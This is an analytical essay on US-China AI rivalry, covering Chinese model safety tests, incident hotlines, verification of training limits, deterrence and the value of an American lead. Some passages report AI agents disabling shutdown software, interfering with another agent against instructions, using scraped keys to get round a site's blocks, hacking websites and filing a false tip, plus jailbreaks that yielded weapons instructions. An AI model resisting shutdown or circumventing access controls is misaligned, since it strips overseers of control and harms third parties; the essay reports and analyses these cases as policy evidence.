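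In late 2025, researchers at China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. It took them about five minutes, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had since blocked the trick, and the company closed the researchers' accounts after a single such request. The researchers contrast the five minutes with tests by the UK's AISI, in which some models withstood attacks for up to seven hours. Their conversations show that a model can satisfy Chinese regulators and still lack basic protection against misuse, though there were only a few of them and they were not a controlled experiment.

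Alex Colville, who wrote the group's analysis, argues that growth and national strategy often override safety in China. Protecting open models better against misuse would probably make them less accessible, and Beijing has made open-source technology a key part of its strategy. Provincial governments also have a long record of ignoring environmental rules to meet growth targets.

One of his examples concerns safety-critical AI. In June 2025 Hello Bike, a bicycle-sharing company, moved into self-driving cars and announced plans for 70,000 vehicles by 2027. Within about six months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in a city in Hunan province, even though China already had several safety standards for self-driving vehicles. An industry insider said the company couldn't have collected enough road data in that time.

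Colville also quotes an official commentary, according to which the national framework will help to "gain international trust" and prepare for Chinese AI to expand abroad. The framework can still be useful with this motive behind it, since Vinh Nguyen hopes that assurance will win foreign customers for American AI too. But foreign trust is worth having only if buyers can check that Chinese companies follow the framework.

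### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025, using 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports separate results for safety and for political content:

| Test | DeepSeek models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave harmful help when testers used publicly known tricks to get round refusals | 95–100% | 5–12% |
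| Tried to send out two-factor login codes after an attacker hijacked the agent | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese government claims in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese government claims in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

The difference is much larger in the first two rows than in the last two. For readers worried about catastrophe, DeepSeek's weak protection against misuse matters far more than its politics.

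CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, without the filters that DeepSeek can add to its online service. This is a fair test of the downloadable models, but it may understate the safety of the service most people use. CAISI is also part of a government that wants to discourage the use of Chinese AI, and the commerce secretary used the results to call reliance on it "dangerous and shortsighted". Even so, the test method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and China Media Project also got past DeepSeek's safeguards easily when it used the company's own website.

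In October 2026, Fangcun AI, an independent Chinese safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

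The most worrying result was that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when the researchers warned it that a shutdown was imminent. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Even so, a shutdown command that fails once in 50 attempts would reach only the lowest of the four safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the researchers had told it not to interfere.

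Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no money or special access from the company. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. That matters because the model was the most popular on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says the assessment was meant to show problems common to large models, not just DeepSeek's. The company's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, explains that reinforcement learning can reward unexpected strategies, some of which cross boundaries people have set. Dong wants outside monitoring while a model is working, and thinks safety checks may have to cover the development process if AI starts to build its successors. Amodei gives the same concern as a reason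 to slow down.

### The Tencent agents

Also in October 2026, Tencent apparently became the first major Chinese company to acknowledge that its agents had behaved in ways it didn't intend. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes the findings of Swarmchasers, a safety research group. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents on infrastructure that the group linked to Tencent's cloud service repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. The information was harmless, such as which entrances people commonly use at parks, museums and zoos.

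When Amap blocked their routine requests, the agents used public web tools, sent requests through other websites, and tried Amap keys and security codes they had found in publicly available software. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts. Most failed or returned nothing useful, but some returned information, including data on visitors to Chengdu Zoo. Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences.

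Tencent said the activity came from its evaluations of third-party models and did not involve its own Hunyuan models. Its review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The company promised to tighten controls on network access and monitor its agents better. In its explanation, Tencent did not say whose models they were or why its controls allowed the behaviour.

The episode was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody has reported any damage. But in both cases, agents responded to an obstacle by looking for unauthorised ways around it. Chinese companies therefore can't assume that loss of control is only an American problem.

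### Disclosure

Tencent made its statement only after outsiders had published their findings. Kyle Chan, in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026), says Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", because they already struggle to win trust abroad. Li told the same reporters that DeepSeek puts much more effort into safety than before but doesn't announce it.

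American companies have disclosed more incidents than Chinese companies, and worse ones. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, and an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip about a homicide. American disclosure has limits too, since Hugging Face reported the July intrusion before OpenAI had noticed that its own agents were involved. American models are more capable and so can do more damage, but American companies also publish more about what goes wrong, so the difference in the number of known incidents is weak evidence of which country's systems are safer.

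Chinese developers partly make up for this silence by releasing open models. Outside researchers can examine these directly, but they need permission to study the inside of a closed American model. American security companies have reported, for example, that Moonshot's Kimi models found ways to get online when they should not have, and that people could trick them into giving instructions for making biological weapons. As Chinese companies keep more of their best models private, this advantage will shrink unless they disclose more.

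Chinese companies have taken some precautions of their own. In the same week as Tencent's statement, ByteDance announced a new unit for the safety of models and agents. Some companies are also deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities.

In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel thinks that China's safety culture is deficient despite its regulations. He considers this a greater source of catastrophic risk than failures of diplomacy or of cooperation between companies. He concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible and not count on agreements with Beijing. The CAISI results support his view of Chinese safeguards in 2025. But the most serious known failures of control happened in American developers' laboratories in 2026, which makes it harder to assume that those developers are the safe ones.

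### How China reads American calls to slow down

China's government responded coldly to Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development. Two days after he published it, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and the American officials who opposed him both wanted to preserve American dominance.

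Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

Ma's prediction was wrong in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training in August. But suspicion of Amodei's plan is reasonable from Beijing's point of view, because a Chinese leader could easily see pacing combined with tighter chip controls as a request to accept second place permanently. Global Times has its own reasons to present the plan this way, and its coverage is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think about loss of control.

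An opinion article in The Brussels Times gives several reasons why China might refuse to slow down. Chinese models seemed to be catching up, so a limit would have frozen the race while the United States was still ahead. China is also adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Cheap Chinese models are winning users, and American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year.

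Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The American lead appeared to grow again in late autumn, and electricity can't replace missing chips. But China could refuse even if it isn't catching up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower keeps racing at levels of danger that would make a leader pause. China's leaders also face little public pressure to slow down. Tse says about 80% of Chinese students in one recent survey thought AI would do more good than harm.

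China's best reason to accept some limits is that the Communist Party doesn't want to lose control of AI any more than Americans do. In the summer of 2026, Xi said that the technology should be "always under human control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He hasn't agreed to slow development. A proposal to prevent loss of control in both countries would fit Xi's requests much better than one that also included a promise to keep China behind.

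## Could the two countries restrain each other?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but not to limit what their developers build. A limit on training would require far more intrusive checks than anything in the published agreements, and researchers are still developing some of the technology needed for those checks.

### What the two governments have agreed

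The two governments first held high-level talks on AI dangers in California in November 2023. When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nonetheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both capitals.

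Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. As the visit ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. But late that night the White House published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

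The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. The two differ mainly in what they call the technology. Both describe talks on "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by or in November. The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

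The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese version, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding either.

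In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "globalist" regulation. A day later he promised "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to NPR. The two statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. Such a deal would be quicker to negotiate, but the two rivals would have to inspect each other unless they accepted an outside agency.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department said on 12 November that Xi would attend, but La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026) noted that Beijing hadn't confirmed this. Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) ("Trump said that Xi Jinping will attend the G20 summit in Miami"). On another occasion he said only that China would send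 someone.

### Incidents, staff and obligations

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Of the experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo thought an alert might follow when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

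The choice of threshold would decide whether the channel covered the best-known incident of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, so the attack meets Triolo's test. It did little economic damage, so it probably fails Chan's. A low threshold would give each government more warning of dangerous behaviour, but each would also have to reveal more about its own companies' failures.

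By mid-November, the governments also had not said publicly which staff would respond to an alert or what steps they would take, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even that might not have produced a quick warning in July, because OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after it began.

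The published outcomes don't bind either country to slow down or set a penalty for breaking a promise. The military understanding is especially vague. A human is involved whether a commander must confirm each strike or can approve a whole operation and let software choose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

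The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take the accident for an act of war. A prompt and credible warning would help, particularly if the two sides had already practised using the channel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence, but thinks the relationship may not support much more than the September results.

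### How inspectors could verify a limit on training

Suppose the two countries agreed that no developer would train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Checking the limit would take several steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Each country declares its AI chips and their locations. The other compares the declaration with factory output, sales and customs records.
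2. **Look for undeclared sites.** Satellites and intelligence agencies search for large buildings with unusual power supplies or cooling equipment.
3. **Inspect data centres.** Inspectors match the chips they find to the declared serial numbers and check how the machines are connected.
4. **Record the computation.** Monitoring devices, or features built into the chips, log how much work the chips do. Developers also save copies of a model at regular points during training.
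5. **Rerun samples.** Inspectors take a saved copy and the data used next, repeat that stretch of training on chips they trust, and compare the result with the following copy.

Inspectors could check a huge training run by rerunning randomly chosen stretches of it. If a developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could work inside a sealed computer system so that the model never left the building. But the method can only show that the declared work matches its records, so it can't reveal a second run on chips that inspectors don't know about.

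A hidden run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 32,000 chips three months, or 8,000 chips a year, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and sustains 40% of that rate. The three-month run would use about 45 megawatts of electricity. If a country had a million such chips and an inventory missed 3% of them, the missed chips would be nearly enough for the three-month run.

Better training methods make the limit harder to enforce each year. At the slower of the two rates MIRI estimates, the computation needed for a given capability falls 16-fold in a year. A secret project that needed 32,000 chips for three months would need only 2,000 a year later. The limit would have to fall as methods improved, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters.

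| Part of the system | What exists | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Incomplete sales and export records | Smuggled chips and undeclared domestic production |
| Satellites and intelligence | Established methods for finding large facilities | Small clusters, or AI chips inside an ordinary data centre |
| On-site inspection | Long experience with nuclear facilities, but no treaty that covers AI | Undeclared sites, or work between visits |
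| Records of computation | Ordinary company logs. Tamper-resistant monitoring is still a research problem. | False logs, or training disguised as service to customers |
| Rerun samples | Research methods that nobody has used to enforce a treaty | Any work on undeclared chips |

Disguising training as customer service is a particular concern because much of reinforcement learning involves a model generating answers, just as it does for customers. Inspectors would therefore need to know how the answers were used, as well as how many operations the chips performed.

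*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification meant to cover one another's weak points. It examines ways to find hidden backdoors in large numbers of chips, to account for duplicated computations and to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. A whistleblower could expose a secret cluster that no monitoring device covers, but promises of protection would be hard to trust in China, where an employee who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk.

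Governments could still reach an agreement without the best verification technology if they accept more intrusive inspections. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the best technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but argue that physical access to data centres can often replace them. For example, inspectors stationed permanently in a data centre can compensate for the lack of chips that reliably record how they have been used. But Chinese inspectors would also have to enter American data centres, and companies would fear losing their secrets.

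Industry has blocked inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters and designing the inspections to protect commercial information. That would make an agreement easier to accept, though small clusters would have to be monitored in other ways.

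Imperfect inspections could still make restraint rational in a trust dilemma. In RAND's example with the larger danger, the United States needs to be more than 50% confident that China will be careful. Suppose it starts out 30% confident, and inspectors would catch a secret project 80% of the time without raising false alarms. A clean report would raise its confidence to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 68%.

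If inspectors caught only half of secret projects, a clean report would raise American confidence to 46%, which is not quite enough.

### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. It is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a government saw a rival trying to build AI that could dominate everyone else, it would sabotage the project. It might begin by secretly corrupting the AI's training, then attack the data centre's systems or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Since each country would expect this response, neither would gain from trying.

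The three think the great powers are already in something like this situation. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance by spelling out how they would escalate and building data centres far from cities. The idea has an advantage over a treaty because China would not have to trust American promises or allow inspectors into its laboratories.

Its main weakness is that governments might not recognise when to act. A missile launch is visible within minutes, whereas a decisive advance in AI could come from a better algorithm on chips already in use, and appear first in an unreleased model. A government could act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acted on suspicion.

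Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers keep copies of their models, so if they lost one data centre they could resume training in another. A project that expected an attack would spread its work across more sites, hide it better or hurry to finish. The United States has far more computing power than China, which would make American development harder to stop for long.

The threat of bombing is hard to believe because the target country has nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Threats of milder cyberattacks are more believable, but the damage would be easier to repair and the attacker harder to identify. A country might even blame a rival for damage that its own agents had caused. Katzke and Futerman see the prospect of such attacks as a reason not to race for superintelligence at all, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope it will keep the peace.

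The proposal may work best as a reason to accept inspections. A country that knows its rival might attack a suspicious data centre benefits from being able to show that nothing alarming is happening there. Deterrence is less useful against loss of control during ordinary development, because neither side would see such development as a bid for domination. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

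### The missile agreements of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their most important weapons while each was preparing for war with the other. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. They also largely froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in a separate five-year agreement.

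The Soviet government had long refused to let foreign inspectors into its territory, so the negotiators limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos and large radars. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. This worked reasonably well. In the 1980s American satellites found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

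The countries had also banned biological weapons that spring, in a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union secretly continued a very large biological weapons programme. Its different conduct under the two agreements suggests that promises alone do little to restrain rivals, but that a government may accept limits when it expects the other side to notice cheating.

An AI agreement could follow SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on missile launchers, by limiting things the other side can count. Chips and large data centres are the nearest equivalents to missile silos because, unlike algorithms, they are physical objects. But a limit on the wrong thing may not restrain either side. SALT I didn't limit warheads, so the US and the Soviet Union put several on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Under a limit on chips, developers would similarly look for ways to get more from each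 chip.

But AI hardware differs from missiles in several ways. AI chips are small enough to carry by hand, while missile silos were large and fixed. The same chips can train a frontier model, run a hospital's software and answer millions of questions from the public, whereas missiles had no commercial use. Both governments owned their missiles, but private companies own most of the relevant data centres and would lose money under a limit.

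Timing is another difference. The proposed incident channel has been compared to the Cold War "red telephone", which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. It took them almost nine more years to agree to limit their long-range missiles. If forecasts of rapid AI progress are even roughly right, Washington and Beijing have less time than that to get from a hotline to limits on AI.

### Does the lead help or hinder a deal?

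Bessent argues that the United States can negotiate with China because it is ahead. The missile talks offer some support for this. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defences. Soviet negotiators became keen to restrict them after Congress approved an American system that looked technically superior. Historians disagree about how much the American programme contributed to this change, but it gave Nixon something to trade.

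The opposing view is that measures to preserve the US lead convince China that any deal is meant to contain it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". The 2024 talks in Switzerland fit this description. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened there, and thought the controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

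The events of November 2026 count against the strongest version of each view. On 16 November, Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Chip controls therefore haven't made talks impossible. But the American lead hasn't secured any Chinese concession that would be hard to keep, because talks and a hotline leave China free to develop whatever it likes.

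Leverage also depends on being willing to give something up. Nixon could win limits on Soviet missile defences because he accepted the same limits on American ones. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent said much the same on 20 November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chip controls can keep China behind, but the US can't trade them for an agreement if it refuses to negotiate over them.

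The form of a limit would largely determine whether China saw it as containment. The table covers a case where China starts 6.5 months behind and both countries comply fully.

| Limit that both countries accept | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| Both stop improving their models at once | China stays behind by the same amount for as long as the halt lasts. |
| Both halve their rate of progress | The gap in capability stays the same, but China needs 13 months to cover it instead of 6.5. |
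| Neither may exceed the level of today's best American model | China catches up, perhaps in about a year, and the lead disappears. |

An equal halt or an equal slowdown would keep China in second place for longer, even though either sounds fair in Washington. A common ceiling is much easier to present in Beijing as an agreement between equals. Because the United States would give up its lead under a common ceiling, accepting one is the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for intrusive inspections. The president would also be hard to persuade, since he said "Whoever wins SI wins" on the day he announced joint guardrails.

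## Is a lost lead worse than a less safe one?

Losing the lead would do lasting harm mainly if AI were by then improving itself too fast for anyone to catch up. Such AI would also be the hardest to control, whichever country built it. A safety measure can therefore be worth some risk to the American lead. But a measure that makes a Chinese lead much more likely could backfire if Chinese developers take fewer precautions.

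### What a lead is worth

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that chip controls would decide whether one side or both had very powerful AI. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he expected a "unipolar world" in which only the United States and its allies had such models, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes his claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make better ones.

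He thought that if China did get the chips, it might overtake the US rather than just match it. In a passage reproduced in Hugging Face's *Why we (don't) need export control*, he suggested that China could put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI. Together with its factories, this might give it a commanding lead in everything. On this argument, the American lead in AI offsets China's existing industrial advantage, so that lead is valuable even if AI never improves explosively.

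A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems more capable than any Nobel laureate. He thought that if one country's armed forces controlled these systems and no other country had anything similar, a war between that country and any other would be like one between humans and mice. The leading country could also use each generation of AI to build the next, and might become very hard to catch.

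Many AI researchers think progress could become that fast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI being able to outperform people at most tasks. These are only opinions, and they don't show that one country could keep the gains to itself.

Scott Alexander takes nearly the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 came out. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but electricity and cars did little to change the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Stealth bombers are more typical, since a country without them still has planes that are slightly easier to detect. Alexander thinks AI is more like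 the bomber, so a country two years behind would still have AI that is only slightly worse.

Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The United States never used that monopoly to disarm its rival.

Alexander makes an exception for the case where AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes an enormous gulf overnight. But he would then expect the leader to lose control of its AI, because nobody would have time to correct one version before the next appeared. He also accuses many people who oppose delay of treating AI inconsistently, as an ordinary technology when they discuss safety and as a decisive one when they discuss China.

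He leaves out a middle case, in which automated research makes a two-month lead worth about four years of progress at today's rate. Four years is a large advantage in weapons or hacking, so the lead would matter a great deal. But developers might still have days or weeks to test each version, so the leader would not be certain to lose control.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) agree with Helen Toner that AI competition has no finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on the national-security law site Lawfare, they argue that a lasting victory would require the winner to conquer its rival, to destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and keep watch on it indefinitely, or to threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Otherwise, the two countries will go on competing. If American policymakers have such a victory in mind, Arbel and Tokson want them to say so openly.

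They also argue that a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek matched the approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after OpenAI released it. OpenAI's release also moved the competition from computing power, where American companies were strongest, towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate.

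Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. They treat AI as different, but frontier AI runs on the chips those machines make. A rival that copied the best American model could run far fewer copies of it than the United States could, so leaks reduce the value of better models more than the value of more compute.

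Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would make a lead permanent, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Their reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a Chinese lead than to an American one. If China moved ahead while the United States was holding back, American companies would still have many times more compute. They could use it to catch up, but only if they noticed in time and China's advantage was not already decisive.

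A lead can also allow time for safety work, which is part of Amodei's case for chip controls. Rendall and colleagues find the same argument in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it could later give up part of its lead for safety. They doubt that the Trump administration would give up part of the lead, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A lead has this benefit only if the country that holds it uses the time for safety work.

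### The argument from authoritarian power

The most serious reason to fear a Chinese lead is what the Communist Party might do with it. Amodei worries about four uses of powerful AI:

- swarms of autonomous drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen;
- surveillance that reads all electronic communication and finds people who disagree with the government;
- propaganda that an AI companion tailors to one person over months or years;
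- strategic advice on how best to use the other three.

Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Obedient AI would remove this limit on their power. Amodei considers the Chinese government the greatest danger because it is autocratic, runs a high-tech surveillance state and governs the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. It has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs.

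The United States also has nuclear weapons, which should deter an attack even from a country with better AI, but Amodei isn't sure they would. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. China might also gain control of other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without doing anything that clearly justified a nuclear response.

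Arbel and Tokson answer that many nuclear systems aren't connected to networks and would be hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Nobody can test either view on AI systems that don't yet exist. Amodei concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, but the same caution is a reason not to rely on untested methods of controlling AI.

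Another reply is that a government can be brutal at home without threatening other countries. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* says Americans should ask whether China is aggressive rather than whether it is autocratic. It points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI.

This distinction lowers the value of an American lead. China can use AI to repress its own people even when its best models are several months behind, and Amodei thinks this may happen by default. An American lead would reduce that harm only if democracies used it to contain the Chinese government, as he hopes they could. But the danger to other countries remains. China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force, and it exports surveillance technology to other autocracies.

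Trying to preserve the lead could also provoke the aggression that Americans fear. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI, because Taiwan makes their most advanced chips. He notes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

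Alexander replies, more speculatively, that even Xi Jinping would have little reason to put people in camps if AI produced almost unlimited wealth and no one could revolt against its owner. Alexander therefore worries much more about surviving the transition than about whose institutions govern afterwards. His argument is too optimistic to count for much, because rulers also persecute people for ideological reasons, and he admits that it fails if the ruler is a sadist.

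### Dangers under any leader

An American lead gives no protection against an accident in an American laboratory. A superintelligence that escaped control could destroy people of any nationality while pursuing some other goal, even if it didn't hate them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

Some people might still prefer that risk to defeat, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The preference is easier to defend if defeat would be permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen, and people living under one can hope to regain their freedom, whereas an extinct species can't recover. But Amodei fears that AI would make a dictatorship extremely hard to overthrow, and if it lasted for centuries, the two outcomes would be closer to equally bad.

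Americans could also lose their freedom to their own government or to a company. Amodei ranks democracies that are strong in AI second on his list of dangers, which also includes AI companies. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, but a handful of people might control an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also thinks the US government could probably record all public conversations without violating the Constitution, and that AI would make the recordings usable.

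The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI could take over, so could anyone who controlled it. He supports export controls but thinks Amodei's adversarial attitude to China makes a good outcome less likely.

American elections, courts and newspapers still provide protections that China lacks. Midterm elections, for example, let voters change control of Congress partway through a president's term. The danger of concentrated power makes an American lead less valuable, though these protections keep the two countries from being equivalent. Suppose severe abuse of power had a 60% chance of following a Chinese lead and a 10% chance of following an American one. Losing the lead to China would then raise the chance of such abuse by 50 percentage points, not the full 60.

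### A break-even test

The inequality for the China objection used C for all the harm from losing the lead, including any extra risk of catastrophe. To compare a lost lead with a less safe one, it helps to count the two separately:

- q is the chance that China leads when AI becomes powerful enough for the lead to matter most;
- L is the harm if China leads, apart from any catastrophe;
- H is the harm from a catastrophe, as before;
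- rU and rC are the risks of catastrophe if the United States or China leads.

The expected loss is then

q × (L + rC × H) + (1 − q) × rU × H.

Suppose, for illustration, q is 10%, rU is 10% and rC is 15%. The total risk of catastrophe is then 10% × 15% plus 90% × 10%, or 10.5%, so the expected loss is 0.10L + 0.105H.

Now suppose that a safety measure cuts rU to 8% but raises q to 15%. The total risk of catastrophe falls to 9.05%, and the expected loss becomes 0.15L + 0.0905H. The measure lowers the expected loss if the reduction of 0.0145H is greater than the increase of 0.05L, so H must be more than about 3.4 times L. The table shows how quickly the answer changes if the same measure has a different effect on q.

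| Chance that China leads, after the measure | Total risk of catastrophe, down or up from 10.5% | When the measure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 8.7% | Always |
| 15% | 9.05% | If H is more than 3.4 times L |
| 25% | 9.75% | If H is more than 20 times L |
| 40% | 10.8% | Never |

In the last row, the measure makes American AI safer but gives the more dangerous developer the lead so often that the world as a whole becomes less safe, so it fails even for someone who doesn't care who leads. With these figures, that happens whenever q is above about 36%.

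The 3.4 threshold means that the measure is worth taking if L is less than 29% of H. Suppose a Chinese lead had a 50% chance of turning into lasting domination, and domination were half as bad as the catastrophe. L would then be 25% of H, and the measure would be narrowly worth taking. If domination were just as bad as the catastrophe, L would be 50% of H, and the measure would not be worth taking. If domination were half as bad but had only a 10% chance of following, L would be 5% of H, and the measure would easily be worth taking.

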